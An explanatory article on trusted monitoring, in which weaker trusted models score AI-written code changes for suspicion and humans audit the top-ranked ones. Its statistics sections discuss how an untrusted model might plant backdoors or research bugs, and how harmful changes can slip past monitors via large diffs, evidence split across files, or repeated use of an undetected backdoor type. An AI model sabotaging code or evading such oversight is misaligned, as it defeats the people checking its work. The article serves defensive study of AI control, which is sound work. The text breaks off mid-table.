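# Trusted monitoring of AI-written code changes by weaker models

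## Why AI-written code is screened before people read it

Trusted monitoring is a method for checking the work of a capable AI model with a second model that people have better reason to trust. In software development, the second model reads each change the first one proposes and scores how suspicious it looks. Human auditors then examine the changes with the highest scores. The method matters because AI models now write most of the code at some companies, far more than the engineers there could read carefully. It builds on code review, a practice older than AI-written code, in which a change is added to a product only after someone other than its writer has looked at it.

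### From a diff to the shared code

A company keeps the code of a product in a repository, a shared store that also holds the history of every file. Programmers edit a copy, and a program compares that copy with the shared one and produces a diff, the record of which lines a proposed change adds, removes or alters. The following diff changes a small function, written in the Python language, that averages the results of an experiment:

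```diff
 def mean_score(results):
-    return sum(results) / len(results)
+    valid = [r for r in results if r is not None]
+    return sum(valid) / len(valid)
```

The change removes the lines marked with a minus sign and adds those marked with a plus sign. The old version averaged all the results and crashed if any were missing (`None` in Python). The new version drops the missing results and averages the rest.

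The programmer submits the diff with a description of its purpose. Developers call the two together a pull request. In code review, a colleague reads the pull request, asks for any corrections it needs, and approves or rejects it. After approval, the programmer can merge the change into the shared code that everyone else builds on.

When an AI model writes the code, a change goes through the same stages, but people are involved in fewer of them. Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* describes the process at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. An engineer says what the change should achieve. Claude writes the code on a remote machine with restricted internet access, checks for security flaws as it works, and opens a pull request. Several review agents (AI models that can use tools and look things up as they work) then read the change, each with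 one narrow concern, while conventional scanning programs add their own findings. Anthropic sorts its code by risk and keeps human review for regulated or critical parts. Elsewhere, automated reviewers can approve a change, and people later check a sample of those approvals, weighted towards the riskier ones. A change to less sensitive code may therefore be merged before anyone has read it.

### More code than people can read

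Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, was handling nearly 10,000 pull requests a week in 2025, according to Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues in *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*. If reviewers spent ten minutes on each, this would take about 1,670 hours a week, the full working time of about forty people. Ten minutes is not much time to review a change of hundreds of lines, and Lamb and colleagues complain that AI-written code is wordy.

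OpenAI's figure is larger, but it counts pull requests from projects outside the company. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's automated code reviewer handled more than 100,000 of these external pull requests a day in October 2025. The figure shows how readily developers already let a model read code first, but it is little guide to the load on any one company. The same tool also reads every pull request inside OpenAI. In a talk of the same title, Trębacz (2025) said that the output of coding agents grows exponentially while human attention does not, and that at some point people no longer understand what is in their own code.

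Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's merged code before February 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In its August 2026 Risk Report, a periodic account of the dangers its models pose, Anthropic described the share as a large majority of the code merged into its production codebases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In its filing to go public, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the codebase in September 2026 and that the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

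The 80% and 90% figures may count different things, because Anthropic did not define a "contribution" in the filing or say how much of Claude's code reaches production without human edits, a gap that Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out. The multiple of 45 may also be measured differently from earlier figures, since one quarter before, Anthropic had put the typical engineer's merged code at only eight times the 2024 level. The company also concedes that counting lines overstates how much more work gets done. But quantity is the right measure for code review, because even a line that adds nothing to the product has to be read. Hiring more engineers does not reduce the load, because engineers review one another's work and each new engineer also writes changes that need review.

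Other companies also report that AI writes a growing share of their code, though the rate of growth varies. Google says that AI generates 75% of its code, up from 50% in late 2025, and Snap says that AI generates more than 65% of its new code. Thubron collected these figures in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written* and warns that the companies do not all measure AI-written code the same way.

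Review gets shallower under this load before it stops altogether. In *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, Anthropic reports that customers say many of their pull requests get "skims rather than deep reads". Clinton recalls that once most developers were running several agents at a time, the team could move only as fast as people could review. At that point, a company can either slow its agents to human reading speed or find a way to choose which changes people should read.

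### The trusted and the untrusted model

Choosing a reviewer is harder if the model that wrote the code might work against the people it writes for. If honest mistakes were the only concern, the company could pick the best reviewer on the market, which might well be that same model. But Trębacz and colleagues expect AI-written code to introduce severe bugs "whether accidentally or intentionally", and they argue that nobody can assume a code-generating system is trustworthy.

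An untrusted model is the capable AI that writes the code and whose intentions its operators cannot take for granted. A model that behaves perfectly is still untrusted if nobody can show that it will continue to do so. A trusted model is one that its operators judge very unlikely to act against them, and it is usually weaker or older. Operators trust it partly because a model that lacks the skill to plan and conceal sabotage is unlikely to be hiding any. However, a weaker model may also fail to recognise what a more capable one has hidden. A monitor is any model that reads another model's work and reports what looks wrong, whether or not it is trusted.

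OpenAI's reviewer and writer are the same underlying model given different tasks, so the reviewer does not fit this arrangement. Trębacz warns that the model could write code in a way that avoids its own checks. A model with a motive to plant a flaw would presumably have the same motive to approve it. Anthropic came closer to trusted monitoring in mid-2026. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the older Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed pull requests while the company was using more capable models internally.

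Screening matters more at companies that build AI, because the code under review helps make the next model. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warned investors that models that build their successors could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate".

### Score, rank, audit, act

Suppose an untrusted model produces 1,000 pull requests in a day and the company's auditors have time to examine 50 of them closely. The audit budget, the share of changes they can examine closely, is then 5%.

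The trusted model reads each of the 1,000 changes and gives it a suspicion score, say from 0 to 100, with higher scores for changes that are more likely to be harmful. A program then sorts the changes by score and sends the top 50 to the auditors. The company does not need to choose a cut-off score in advance, because the fiftieth change on the list sets it for that day. It also doesn't matter if the trusted model scores every change 20 points too high, as long as the harmful changes still rank above the harmless ones.

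Unlike a hurried reviewer, the auditors can run the code, read the files it depends on and check whether the change does anything its description does not call for. The other 950 changes go ahead with the usual automated tests and whatever lighter review the company gives them.

When auditors find something harmful, the company blocks the change and has a person or the trusted model write a replacement. If the harm looks deliberate, the company also has reason to restrict or withdraw the model that wrote the change and to search its other work, including the other 999 changes and everything it merged last month. All of this is easier before the change is merged. Datadog's system checks changes that have already been merged into the shared code, so security engineers responding to an alert may be investigating code that is already in use.

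Researchers set out this arrangement in work published in 2023, for the case of code with planted backdoors.

### What the numbers mean

Suppose also that 10 of the day's 1,000 changes are harmful, and that the 50 changes the auditors receive include 8 of those 10. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| | Flagged for audit | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes | 8 | 2 | 10 |
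| Harmless changes | 42 | 948 | 990 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all changes that are harmful, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. The catch rate, often called recall, is the share of harmful changes that the monitor flags, 8 of 10, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless changes that it flags, 42 of 990, or about 4.2%. Precision is the share of flagged changes that are harmful, 8 of 50, or 16%.

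The false positive rate and precision are easy to confuse, but a monitor can have a low false positive rate and still have low precision. Here the monitor flags only 4.2% of harmless changes, yet 84% of the changes the auditors read that day are harmless, because harmless changes outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1. That percentage rises as harmful changes become rarer.

A real company cannot fill in this table because its auditors examine only 50 of the changes. It will not learn about the 2 harmful ones among the other 950 unless they do damage and someone traces the damage back to them. Catch rates therefore come from tests on changes already known to be harmful or harmless. Lamb and colleagues found no existing collection of malicious pull requests, so they spent months assembling a test set from real attacks, simulated attacks and harmless changes from Datadog's own repositories.

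### Bugs, backdoors and research bugs

So far, "harmful" has covered quite different kinds of fault. One kind is the accidental bug. The new version of the averaging function above contains one. If every result is missing, it divides by zero and the program stops. Bugs like this are usually easy to notice. *When AI builds itself* describes a large-scale example, in which a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic. Claude traced the crashes to a single obscure debugging flag in about two hours.

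A backdoor is code that someone plants on purpose to give hidden access, or hidden behaviour under some condition. The textbook example is a login check that accepts a secret password as well as the correct one. It works normally for anyone who does not know the secret, so ordinary tests pass. Lamb and colleagues describe a real piece of planted code in tj-actions/changed-files, an add-on that software projects run automatically when they build their programs. An attacker used a compromised access token to insert a change that copied secrets from the build machines' memory into their logs. The attacker encoded the telltale parts and made the change look like the work of an automated updating account. The code copied secrets as soon as it ran and left no lasting way in, so it does not quite fit the definition of a backdoor. But it shows the two things a monitor can look for, which are a capability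 that the stated purpose does not need and an effort to hide it.

A research bug is a fault in experiment code that makes a scientific result wrong or misleading, whether or not anyone intended it. The averaging function may also contain one. Suppose the experiment tests an AI system on 100 tasks, and code elsewhere records a missing result whenever the system fails to finish a task. The system finishes 60 tasks with an average score of 0.90 and fails the other 40. If failures count as zero, the true average is 0.54, but the new function reports 0.90 without crashing. The same three-line diff would be a sensible repair in an experiment where a missing result only means that a file failed to load.

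According to thezvi's summary, Anthropic's August 2026 report lists code backdoors that help future misaligned models and targeted undermining of safety research as separate routes to catastrophe. Evaluation faults also occur without any sign of sabotage. Trębacz and colleagues say that OpenAI's reviewer exposed inconsistencies in datasets the company had previously trusted.

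## How a model gives a code change a suspicion score

A monitor that reads only the three-line diff cannot tell whether the new averaging function contains a research bug, because that depends on code elsewhere in the repository. Its score therefore depends on what its operators let it read and on how they turn its judgement into a number.

### The diff, the description and the author

The smallest input is the bare diff. In the averaging example, it would lead a careful reader to ask why results are missing. *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how often the diff is enough. Engineers labeled how much code a reviewer needs to see to make each of its 1,505 review comments on 200 pull requests. The changed lines were enough for 754 comments. Another 518 needed the whole file, and 233 needed other files or the details of the pull request.

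The description states a purpose that the monitor can compare with the code. If the averaging change comes with the description "stop the crash when a file fails to load", the monitor can check whether failed files are the source of the missing results. But an untrusted model writes its own descriptions, so the monitor has to treat them as claims to check.

Datadog also tells the model who wrote the change and what type of repository it belongs to. Lamb and colleagues show how Datadog's system used these details when it reviewed an attack on Nx, a set of tools for building software. The strongest evidence was in the code, which sent a publishing password to an outside website. But the system's written reasons also included that the author appeared to be an outsider and that the change's message contained an attempt to switch off the automatic checks.

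Author data is less useful when the same AI model writes nearly every change. Meta tracks the type of task instead. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that works from "runbooks", each a set of prewritten instructions for one kind of change. A runbook's changes qualify for automatic approval only if none of them caused a production incident in the previous 60 days and people rarely reverted or rejected them. This is sensible protection against accidents, which tend to recur, but weaker protection against deliberate harm, because a model with a clean record could still cause harm later.

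### Looking things up and running the code

With access to the repository, a monitor could open the file that records missing results and find that they stand for failed tasks. If it could also run code, it could run both versions of the function on the experiment's results and measure how much the average rises when failed tasks are excluded.

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI tested how much this access helps by comparing a GPT-5 reviewer that saw only the diff with one that could also search the repository and run code. People judged the reviewers' comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. The reviewer with access caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. The diff-only reviewer was faster and still found many serious problems, but it also raised many false alarms. Training a model specifically for code review improved the results further. OpenAI added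 repository access and code execution together, so the comparison does not show which helped more.

Zhang and colleagues got a less favourable result. Given only the changed code and the pull request's title and description, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 42.9% of the known issues, and 8.7% of its comments were correct. As an agent that could explore the repository, it found only 10.1% of the issues, but 39.9% of its comments were correct. For GPT-5.2, the share of issues found fell from 47.1% to 3.0%, while the share of correct comments rose only from 7.0% to 9.9%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the agents focus too narrowly on what they choose to look up. The agents may also find fewer issues because they comment far less often. Claude made 1.7 comments per piece of changed code without repository access and fewer than 0.1 with it. A reviewer that comments only when it is sure in effect sets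 its own cut-off, which a monitor that must score every change cannot do. The low catch rates may therefore reflect when these agents choose to comment more than what they notice.

Pasting more code into the prompt is a poor substitute for letting the monitor look things up. Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, tested eight models on 350 pull requests. Given the diff and a short summary, the models found between 15% and 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. All eight did worse when Kumar added material from the surrounding files, and worse again with information about the tests. The prompts grew only from about 2,000 to 2,500 tokens (units of text, often a short word or part of one), so length probably isn't the whole explanation. Carefully chosen context can help a little. In *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026), adding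 nearby code and similar changes improved one measure of review quality by 3.76 percentage points when the model listed every issue it found, but by only 1.16 points when it reported just the main issue.

### The writing model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read this too. If the model that changed the averaging function had written that leaving out failed tasks would raise the score, the monitor would learn that the model expected this effect, which the code alone could not show. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that this written reasoning is an incomplete record of how a model reaches its answer but can still add a valuable layer of safety. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the newest models can solve harder problems than earlier ones without writing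 their reasoning down. A monitor therefore has good reason to raise a change's score if the reasoning is suspicious, but innocent reasoning only weakly justifies lowering it.

### Verdicts and ratings

The simplest output is a verdict. Datadog's system labels each change benign or malicious and explains why, which works well if alerts are rare enough for people to investigate all of them. This is a problem when auditors review a fixed number of changes. If they have time for 50 of the day's 1,000 changes, they have no way to tell which 50 to read when the monitor flags 120, or how to choose the other 30 when it flags only 20.

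A model's yes-or-no verdict can also be a weak signal. Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, studied 2,980 code changes at Amazon Prime Video, 149 of which had led to incidents. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 six labelled examples and asked it for a verdict on each change. It caught 78% of the risky changes with a precision of 16%, so it flagged roughly 740 changes to catch about 116. A much smaller statistical model caught about the same number while flagging fewer than 130. It used 28 measurements of each change, such as how deeply the code was nested and how many style rules it broke.

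The comparison favours the statistical model because it learned from Prime Video's own incident records, while Claude saw only six examples. The statistical model's advantage might also shrink if the harm were deliberate, because Kurup and colleagues found that complicated code was the best sign of risk, and a backdoor can be short and simple.

Operators can instead ask for a suspicion rating, say from 0 to 10. Meta's automated reviewer compares each change with a list of safe signs, such as added tests or the removal of unused code, and a list of danger signs, such as logic errors or exposed passwords. It approves a change only if everything in it looks safe and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10, according to Adams and colleagues. A rating out of 10 is precise enough for deciding whether to approve a change, but too coarse for ranking changes. With 1,000 changes and 11 possible ratings,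 at least 91 changes must share a rating. If 30 changes get a suspicion rating of 8 or higher and another 90 get a 7, auditors who can review 50 changes would have to pick the last 20 at random from the 90.

Ratings can also be inconsistent from one code change to another. A model that judges one change at a time has no overall view of risk, so its 7 for one change may mean the same as its 5 for another. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of code changes at Meta, raises this problem.

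The same question can give a finer score. Before a model writes a digit, it assigns a probability to each digit it could write. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) uses these probabilities to compute an average rating on a scale from 0 to 5. If a model puts 70% on 1, 20% on 2 and 10% on 3, the average is 1.4. If it puts 60% on 1, 20% on 2 and 20% on 3, the average is 1.6. The most likely digit is 1 in both cases, so the written rating usually wouldn't show the difference.

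### Reading a probability from two logits

*A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, July 2026) describes Meta's method. A Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, which Meta had trained further on its own past diffs, receives a change's title, summary, test plan and code. Meta prompts the model to answer with a single token, 1 if the change could cause an outage and 0 if not.

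The system does not simply take that answer. A language model gives every token it could write next a raw output score, known as a logit. Meta's system takes the logits for 0 and 1 (call them l0 and l1) and turns them into a single risk score. The standard way to do this is:

```
s = e^(l1) / (e^(l0) + e^(l1))
```

Here e is the constant 2.718..., and s is the probability of a 1 if 0 and 1 are the only possible answers. Only the difference between the two logits matters, because adding the same amount to both leaves s unchanged. If l1 is 3 lower than l0, e^(l1 - l0) is e^(-3), or about 0.0498, and s is about 0.0498 / 1.0498, or 4.7%.

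| l1 - l0 | Score | More likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| -5 | 0.7% | 0 |
| -3 | 4.7% | 0 |
| -1 | 26.9% | 0 |
| 0 | 50% | Neither |
| 2 | 88.1% | 1 |

The score ranks the changes in the top three rows, which a yes/no verdict would treat alike. The change at 4.7% scores about seven times as high as the one at 0.7%. Ranking matters when harm is rare. If only five changes in a day score above 50%, the auditors can still use their other 45 audits on the next most suspicious ones.

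The method does not depend on a very large model. In *DRS-OSS*, Sayedsalehi, Rigby and Mockus (2025) built an open-source scorer from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The 0-or-1 answer performed about as well as a small added layer that outputs one score directly. The added layer is cheaper to run, but it requires access to the model's inner workings, which companies that sell closed models do not give. If a company does not reveal token probabilities either, its customers can ask the model the same question many times and count the 1s, but telling 4.7% from 0.7% would take something like a hundred attempts per change.

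The single-token answer comes without an explanation, but Meta's engineers wanted to know why their changes looked risky. Liu and colleagues therefore highlighted the parts of each diff that the model gave most weight to. They tested this on changes where experts had identified the lines that caused an outage. The two highest-ranked blocks of changed lines included a line at fault 54% of the time and made up 26% of the diff on average. Of the 55 pieces of feedback, 48 were negative, and some engineers complained that the tool highlighted test files and routine code. Datadog's model writes explanations, but Liu and colleagues chose not to have theirs do so because it might invent them.

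Meta's score predicts outages, which are mostly accidents. To get a suspicion score, operators would have to ask the model about harmful intent or effect, and they would have far fewer examples to train on. The training set for Meta's 2024 version included 1,981 diffs that had caused severe faults, while Datadog had to assemble its malicious examples by hand.

### What calibration means

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the predicted event happens. Among 100 changes that a calibrated monitor scores at 30%, about 30 are harmful.

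A score can rank changes well without being calibrated, as Meta's 2024 training method shows. Only 0.23% of the changes in the training data had caused severe faults. A model could be right almost every time by always answering 0, so Abreu and colleagues adjusted the mix to five harmless changes for every harmful one. A model trained on that mix scores changes as if one in six were harmful, but the real figure at Meta is about one in 500. If nothing else distorted the scores, correcting them would mean dividing the odds of harm by about 100. A score of 50% would become about 1%, and 4.7% would become about 0.05%, but the ranking would stay the same.

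Shahini, Bartel and Pohl (2025), in *On the calibration of Just-in-time Defect Prediction*, measured the problem in three older programs that predict which code changes contain faults. They grouped the predictions by score and compared each group's average score with the share of its changes that were actually faulty. The average of these gaps, with larger groups given more weight, is the expected calibration error. It was about 35% for the worst program and 3% to 9% for the best, depending on which project's code they used.

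A low average error can hide large errors among the changes that matter most. Suppose a monitor scores 900 changes at 2% and 9 of them (1%) are harmful, so the score is one percentage point too high. It scores another 100 at 30% and 10 of them (10%) are harmful, so the score is 20 points too high. Averaged over all 1,000 changes, the expected calibration error is only 2.9 points, even though the scores near the top of the list are three times the actual rate of harm.

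Platt scaling and temperature scaling are simple ways to adjust the scores. Platt scaling multiplies the logit difference by one number and adds another, and both numbers are fitted to changes whose outcome is known. Temperature scaling only divides the difference by a number, so a score of 50% stays at 50%. It could not undo the effect of Meta's training mix, because that requires lowering every score. In tests by Shahini and colleagues, Platt scaling helped the two worst-calibrated programs considerably but made little difference to the best-calibrated one, while temperature scaling had varied results.

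Neither adjustment normally changes the order of the list, so calibration matters mainly if a company uses a fixed cut-off. Kurup and colleagues, for example, found that a cut-off of 0.2 worked better for their statistical model than the usual 0.5. Calibration also matters if the errors are uneven. A monitor that overrates changes in one programming language and underrates them in another will rank some harmful changes in the second language too low.

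Calibrated scores can also help a company estimate how many harmful changes its auditors miss. If the 950 changes that nobody audits have an average score of 0.2%, about two of them are probably harmful. But the company can trust this estimate only if it has checked the scores against known cases, and it will have many more known cases of outages than of sabotage.

Meta avoids some of these difficulties by reporting risk as a percentile. A setting of P5, for example, lets through only the 5% of diffs with the lowest risk. Percentiles stay the same even if every score is too high, but they don't show how dangerous a change actually is, because some changes will be in the riskiest 1% even on a day when none is harmful.

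### Cutting up long diffs

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once. The open-source scorer from Sayedsalehi and colleagues accepts up to 22,000 tokens, while a large software upgrade can change hundreds of thousands of lines. Datadog's early tests also showed that its monitor judged large changes less well, and attackers know that large changes are a good place to hide malicious code.

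Lamb and colleagues split a long diff into pieces, and split those again if they are still too long. Their system cuts just before a new file begins if it can, otherwise at the end of a line, and in the middle of a line only as a last resort. The monitor judges the pieces one after another, and the whole change gets the worst verdict that any piece received. In Datadog's example, six of seven pieces look benign and one looks malicious, so the system reports the change as malicious.

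The same rule works for scores, and it is safer than averaging. If one piece scores 90 out of 100 and the other six score 2 each, the average is below 15, and the change could easily miss the audit. Keeping the highest score puts the change near the top of the list.

Scoring a change in pieces also produces more false alarms, because each extra piece is another chance for a mistake. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless pieces. A harmless change in seven pieces gets through only if the monitor flags none of them. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of this is 0.995^7, or about 96.6%, so the monitor flags about 3.4% of such changes. With 50 pieces, it flags about 22%. To flag only 0.5% of harmless seven-piece changes, the monitor would have to wrongly flag only about 0.07% of pieces. In practice, the pieces of one change often resemble each other, so mistakes tend to cluster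 in the same changes and the real false alarm rates will be somewhat lower. Even so, auditors will spend a disproportionate amount of time on long harmless changes.

Splitting also takes time. The number of requests to the model grows quickly with the size of the diff, so Datadog allows long waits and limits both the number of pieces and how many times the system can split them. Lamb and colleagues do not explain what happens to the rest of a diff that reaches either limit.

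A monitor can also miss a fault when the code that reveals it is split across different pieces. Suppose a pull request changes one file to record failed tasks as missing results and another to leave missing results out of the average. A monitor that reads the files separately could reasonably give both a low score.

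## How many changes to send to human auditors

Once every change has a score, a company has to decide how many of the most suspicious ones its auditors should review. Suppose AI models propose 10,000 changes in a week and 10 of them are harmful. Five auditors who each work 40 hours and review one change per hour can examine 200, so the audit budget is 2% of changes.

The auditors take the 200 changes with the highest scores, which include 6 of the 10 harmful ones. The catch rate is 60%, compared with 2% if they picked changes at random. Precision is 6 in 200, or 3%. If the auditors recognise half of the harmful changes they examine, they stop 3 of the 10. Of the 7 that get through, 4 scored too low to be audited and the auditors missed 3. The auditors would stop 5 if the top 200 included all 10 harmful changes, or 6 if they instead recognised every harmful change in the current 200.

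### Why accuracy is the wrong measure

Accuracy is the share of all changes that a monitor sorts correctly. In this example it is 98.02%, because the monitor flags 6 harmful changes and leaves 9,796 harmless ones unflagged. Accuracy would be 98.1% if the monitor put all 10 harmful changes in the top 200 and 97.9% if it put none there, so raising the catch rate from 0% to 100% raises accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. A monitor that flagged nothing would have a higher accuracy than any of these, at 99.9%.

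In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained five open models to spot vulnerable functions and tested them on about 25,900 functions, 695 of them vulnerable. All five were about 97% accurate, but a program that called every function safe would be equally accurate. When they set each model's cut-off so that it flagged at most 0.5% of the safe functions, the models missed between 89% and 92% of the vulnerable ones. The F1 score, which combines precision and catch rate, can also mislead. On an older and easier dataset, one model had an F1 score of 63% but still missed 82% of vulnerable functions under the 0.5% limit.

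These models are now well out of date, but the measure is still good. When harmful changes are rare, fixing the false positive rate is almost the same as fixing the audit budget. In the example above, the monitor flags 194 of 9,990 harmless changes, a false positive rate of 1.94%, and the budget is 2%.

Catch rates are hard to compare if they come from different cut-offs. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had AI auditors read 110 defective and 150 correct Python programs eight times each. The first auditor raised a serious objection to 30.0% of the defective programs and 16.0% of the correct ones. A stronger model, from the same company as the model that wrote the code, did so for only 3.6% and 3.3%. When Dong counted minor objections too, the stronger model caught 59.1% of the defective programs and the first auditor 34.5%, but the stronger model also flagged more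 of the correct ones, 34.0% against 19.3%. Which auditor catches more defective programs therefore depends on what counts as a flag, and all four false positive rates are too high for a 2% budget.

### False alarms when harm is rare

For a fixed audit budget, precision follows from the other quantities:

```
precision = catch rate × base rate / audit budget
          = 0.60 × 0.001 / 0.02
          = 0.03
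```

If harmful changes were ten times rarer, the monitor's precision would fall to 0.3%, even though it would distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones just as well. Auditors would then examine about 330 changes for each harmful one they saw.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) works through the same problem for alarms that warn of computer break-ins. Axelsson imagined a site that produces a million log records a day, of which 20 come from intruders. If a detector catches all 20 but also flags one in 1,000 of the harmless records, only about 2% of its alarms are real. For two-thirds to be real, it can flag only about one harmless record in 100,000. Axelsson expected a security officer who saw mostly false alarms to learn to ignore them all. A fixed audit budget at least keeps the number of alarms steady, and auditors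 can know in advance that nearly everything they examine will be harmless.

Precision measured in tests rarely carries over to real use, because test sets usually contain a much higher share of harmful code. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), the best detector, a model specialised for security, had a precision of 90.4% and a false positive rate of 9.7%. Its other scores imply that it caught about 84% of the flaws and that about half of the test code was vulnerable. If only one change in 1,000 were harmful, the same detector would have a precision of about 0.9%. It would flag nearly 980 of the company's 10,000 changes, almost five times as many as the auditors can examine.

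The general-purpose frontier models in the same test had false positive rates from 15% to 46%, or roughly 1,500 to 4,600 false alarms per 10,000 changes. Those rates come from yes-or-no verdicts. A company could instead ask the models for scores and send auditors only the top 2% of changes, but the catch rate would fall, and the published verdicts don't show by how much.

### Catching one of several attempts

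Stopping 3 harmful changes in 10 looks poor, but an AI model that wanted to do harm might have to try more than once. Let p be the chance that the company stops any one harmful change, here 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. One harmful change gets through with probability 1 - p. If the attempts are independent, all n of them get through with probability (1 - p)^n. The chance of stopping at least one is therefore:

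```
1 - (1 - p)^n
```

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, this is 1 - 0.7^5, or 83%.

| Harmful changes attempted | Chance of stopping at least one | Chance of stopping all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 9% |
| 5 | 83% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 97% | 0.0006% |

The middle column applies if a single catch is enough to stop the author. This is often true of AI-written code, since one model may have written all 10,000 changes and the company can withdraw that model. Even then, an average of 2.3 harmful changes would get through before the first catch if the model kept trying. The auditors also have to recognize the harmful change as deliberate, because if they take a backdoor for an honest mistake, they will fix it and keep using the model.

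The right-hand column matters if one miss can cause serious harm. For example, a backdoor that copies the company's passwords to an outsider does its damage even if the auditors stop the next four backdoors.

The formula is also too optimistic if misses are correlated. Suppose there are two kinds of backdoor, and the company stops 60% of the first kind and none of the second. A model that picks one kind at random faces a 30% chance of being stopped on its first attempt, as before. But if it uses the same kind all five times, the chance of catching it at least once is just under 50%, where the formula gives 83%, and more attempts would never raise that chance above 50%.

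Dong's results show how strong this effect can be. The first auditor caught 10.7% of the defective programs in one reading and 30.0% in eight, whereas eight independent readings would have caught about 60%. Because the auditor reread the same programs, this doesn't directly test repeated sabotage, but it does show that a model can keep missing some faults however often it looks.

Using several different models helps, but it also produces false alarms. When Dong pooled twenty readings from three families of models, the catch rate rose to 48.2%, but the auditors flagged 36.0% of the correct programs. Different models also tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become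 more alike as the models become more capable. A company that adds a second monitor should therefore measure how many extra harmful changes it catches, because multiplying the two miss rates will usually overestimate how much the pair catches.

The same formula gives the number of random audits a company needs. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose audits that test whether the people responsible for AI-assisted research understand it. If 5% of projects would fail, auditing 45 at random gives a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. Bodkin and colleagues recommend choosing some audits at random even when warning signs could guide the choice, because only a random sample gives a fair picture of trends.

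Random audits of code changes would have a similar benefit, since they would include changes that the monitor scored low. But they would find rare harmful changes slowly. If one change in 1,000 is harmful, the company needs about 2,300 random audits for a 90% chance of including at least one harmful change. That would take the five auditors more than eleven weeks, with no time left for the changes that scored high.

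### Two overlapping curves

The catch rate at a given budget depends on how far apart the scores of harmful and harmless changes are. In a simple model, both sets of scores follow normal distributions (bell curves) of the same width, and the centre of the harmful curve is d standard deviations higher.

To flag 2% of harmless changes, the company sets the cut-off 2.05 standard deviations above the average harmless score. The catch rate is the part of the harmful curve that lies above this cut-off:

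```
catch rate = Φ(d - 2.05)
```

The catch rate is Φ(d − 2.05), where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its centre. For d = 3, the catch rate is Φ(0.95), or about 83%. For d = 1, it is Φ(-1.05), or about 15%. A different audit budget changes only the 2.05.

| Separation (d) | Catch rate at 2% false positives | At 5% | At 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
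| 1 | 15% | 26% | 39% | 84% |
| 2 | 48% | 64% | 76% | 98% |
| 3 | 83% | 91% | 96% | 99.9% |

The monitor in the worked example has a catch rate of 60% and a d of about 2.3. For a company whose monitor has a d of 2, five times as many audits would raise the catch rate from 48% to 76%. A monitor with a d of 3 would raise it to 83% with no extra audits.

Researchers often summarise a monitor's performance with the AUC, the chance that a random harmful change scores higher than a random harmless one. (AUC stands for "area under the curve", where the curve plots the catch rate against the false positive rate at every possible cut-off.) In this model, a d of 2 gives an AUC of 92%, but the monitor still misses more than half of the harmful changes at a 2% budget.

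Reporting the catch rate at a given budget is therefore useful too. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports this rate for a program that predicts which AI-written changes will take the most work to review. Its AUC is above 95%, and the 20% of changes with the highest predictions include over two-thirds of those that take the most work. The program uses facts such as the number of files and lines in a change to predict review effort, not harm.

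Real scores may not form two bell curves. Suppose half of the harmful changes are easy to spot (d = 4) and half look exactly like harmless ones (d = 0). At a 2% budget, the monitor catches about 50% of harmful changes, much like a monitor with a d of 2. At a 10% budget, it catches only 55%, while the two-curve model with a d of 2 predicts 76%. Because the catch rate at one budget doesn't reliably predict the rate at another, a company should test its monitor at the budget it plans to use.

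### Meta's diff risk scores

Meta has measured catch rates for accidental failures at several budgets. It used to block almost all code changes at busy times such as Black Friday, when an outage would affect more users and fewer engineers were available to fix it. With a risk score, it could hold back only the riskiest 5% of changes at weekends and up to 50% at the busiest times.

In 2024, Abreu and colleagues compared several ways to compute the score. They tested each one on about 181,000 diffs from July to October 2023, of which 305 had caused severe faults. The method Meta was using at the time was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model. It used facts about each diff, such as the number of files touched, the author's experience and whether the same files had caused severe faults before, but not the code itself.

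| Share of severe faults caught | Holding back 5% of diffs | Holding back 10% | Holding back 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 18.7% | 27.9% | 84.6% |
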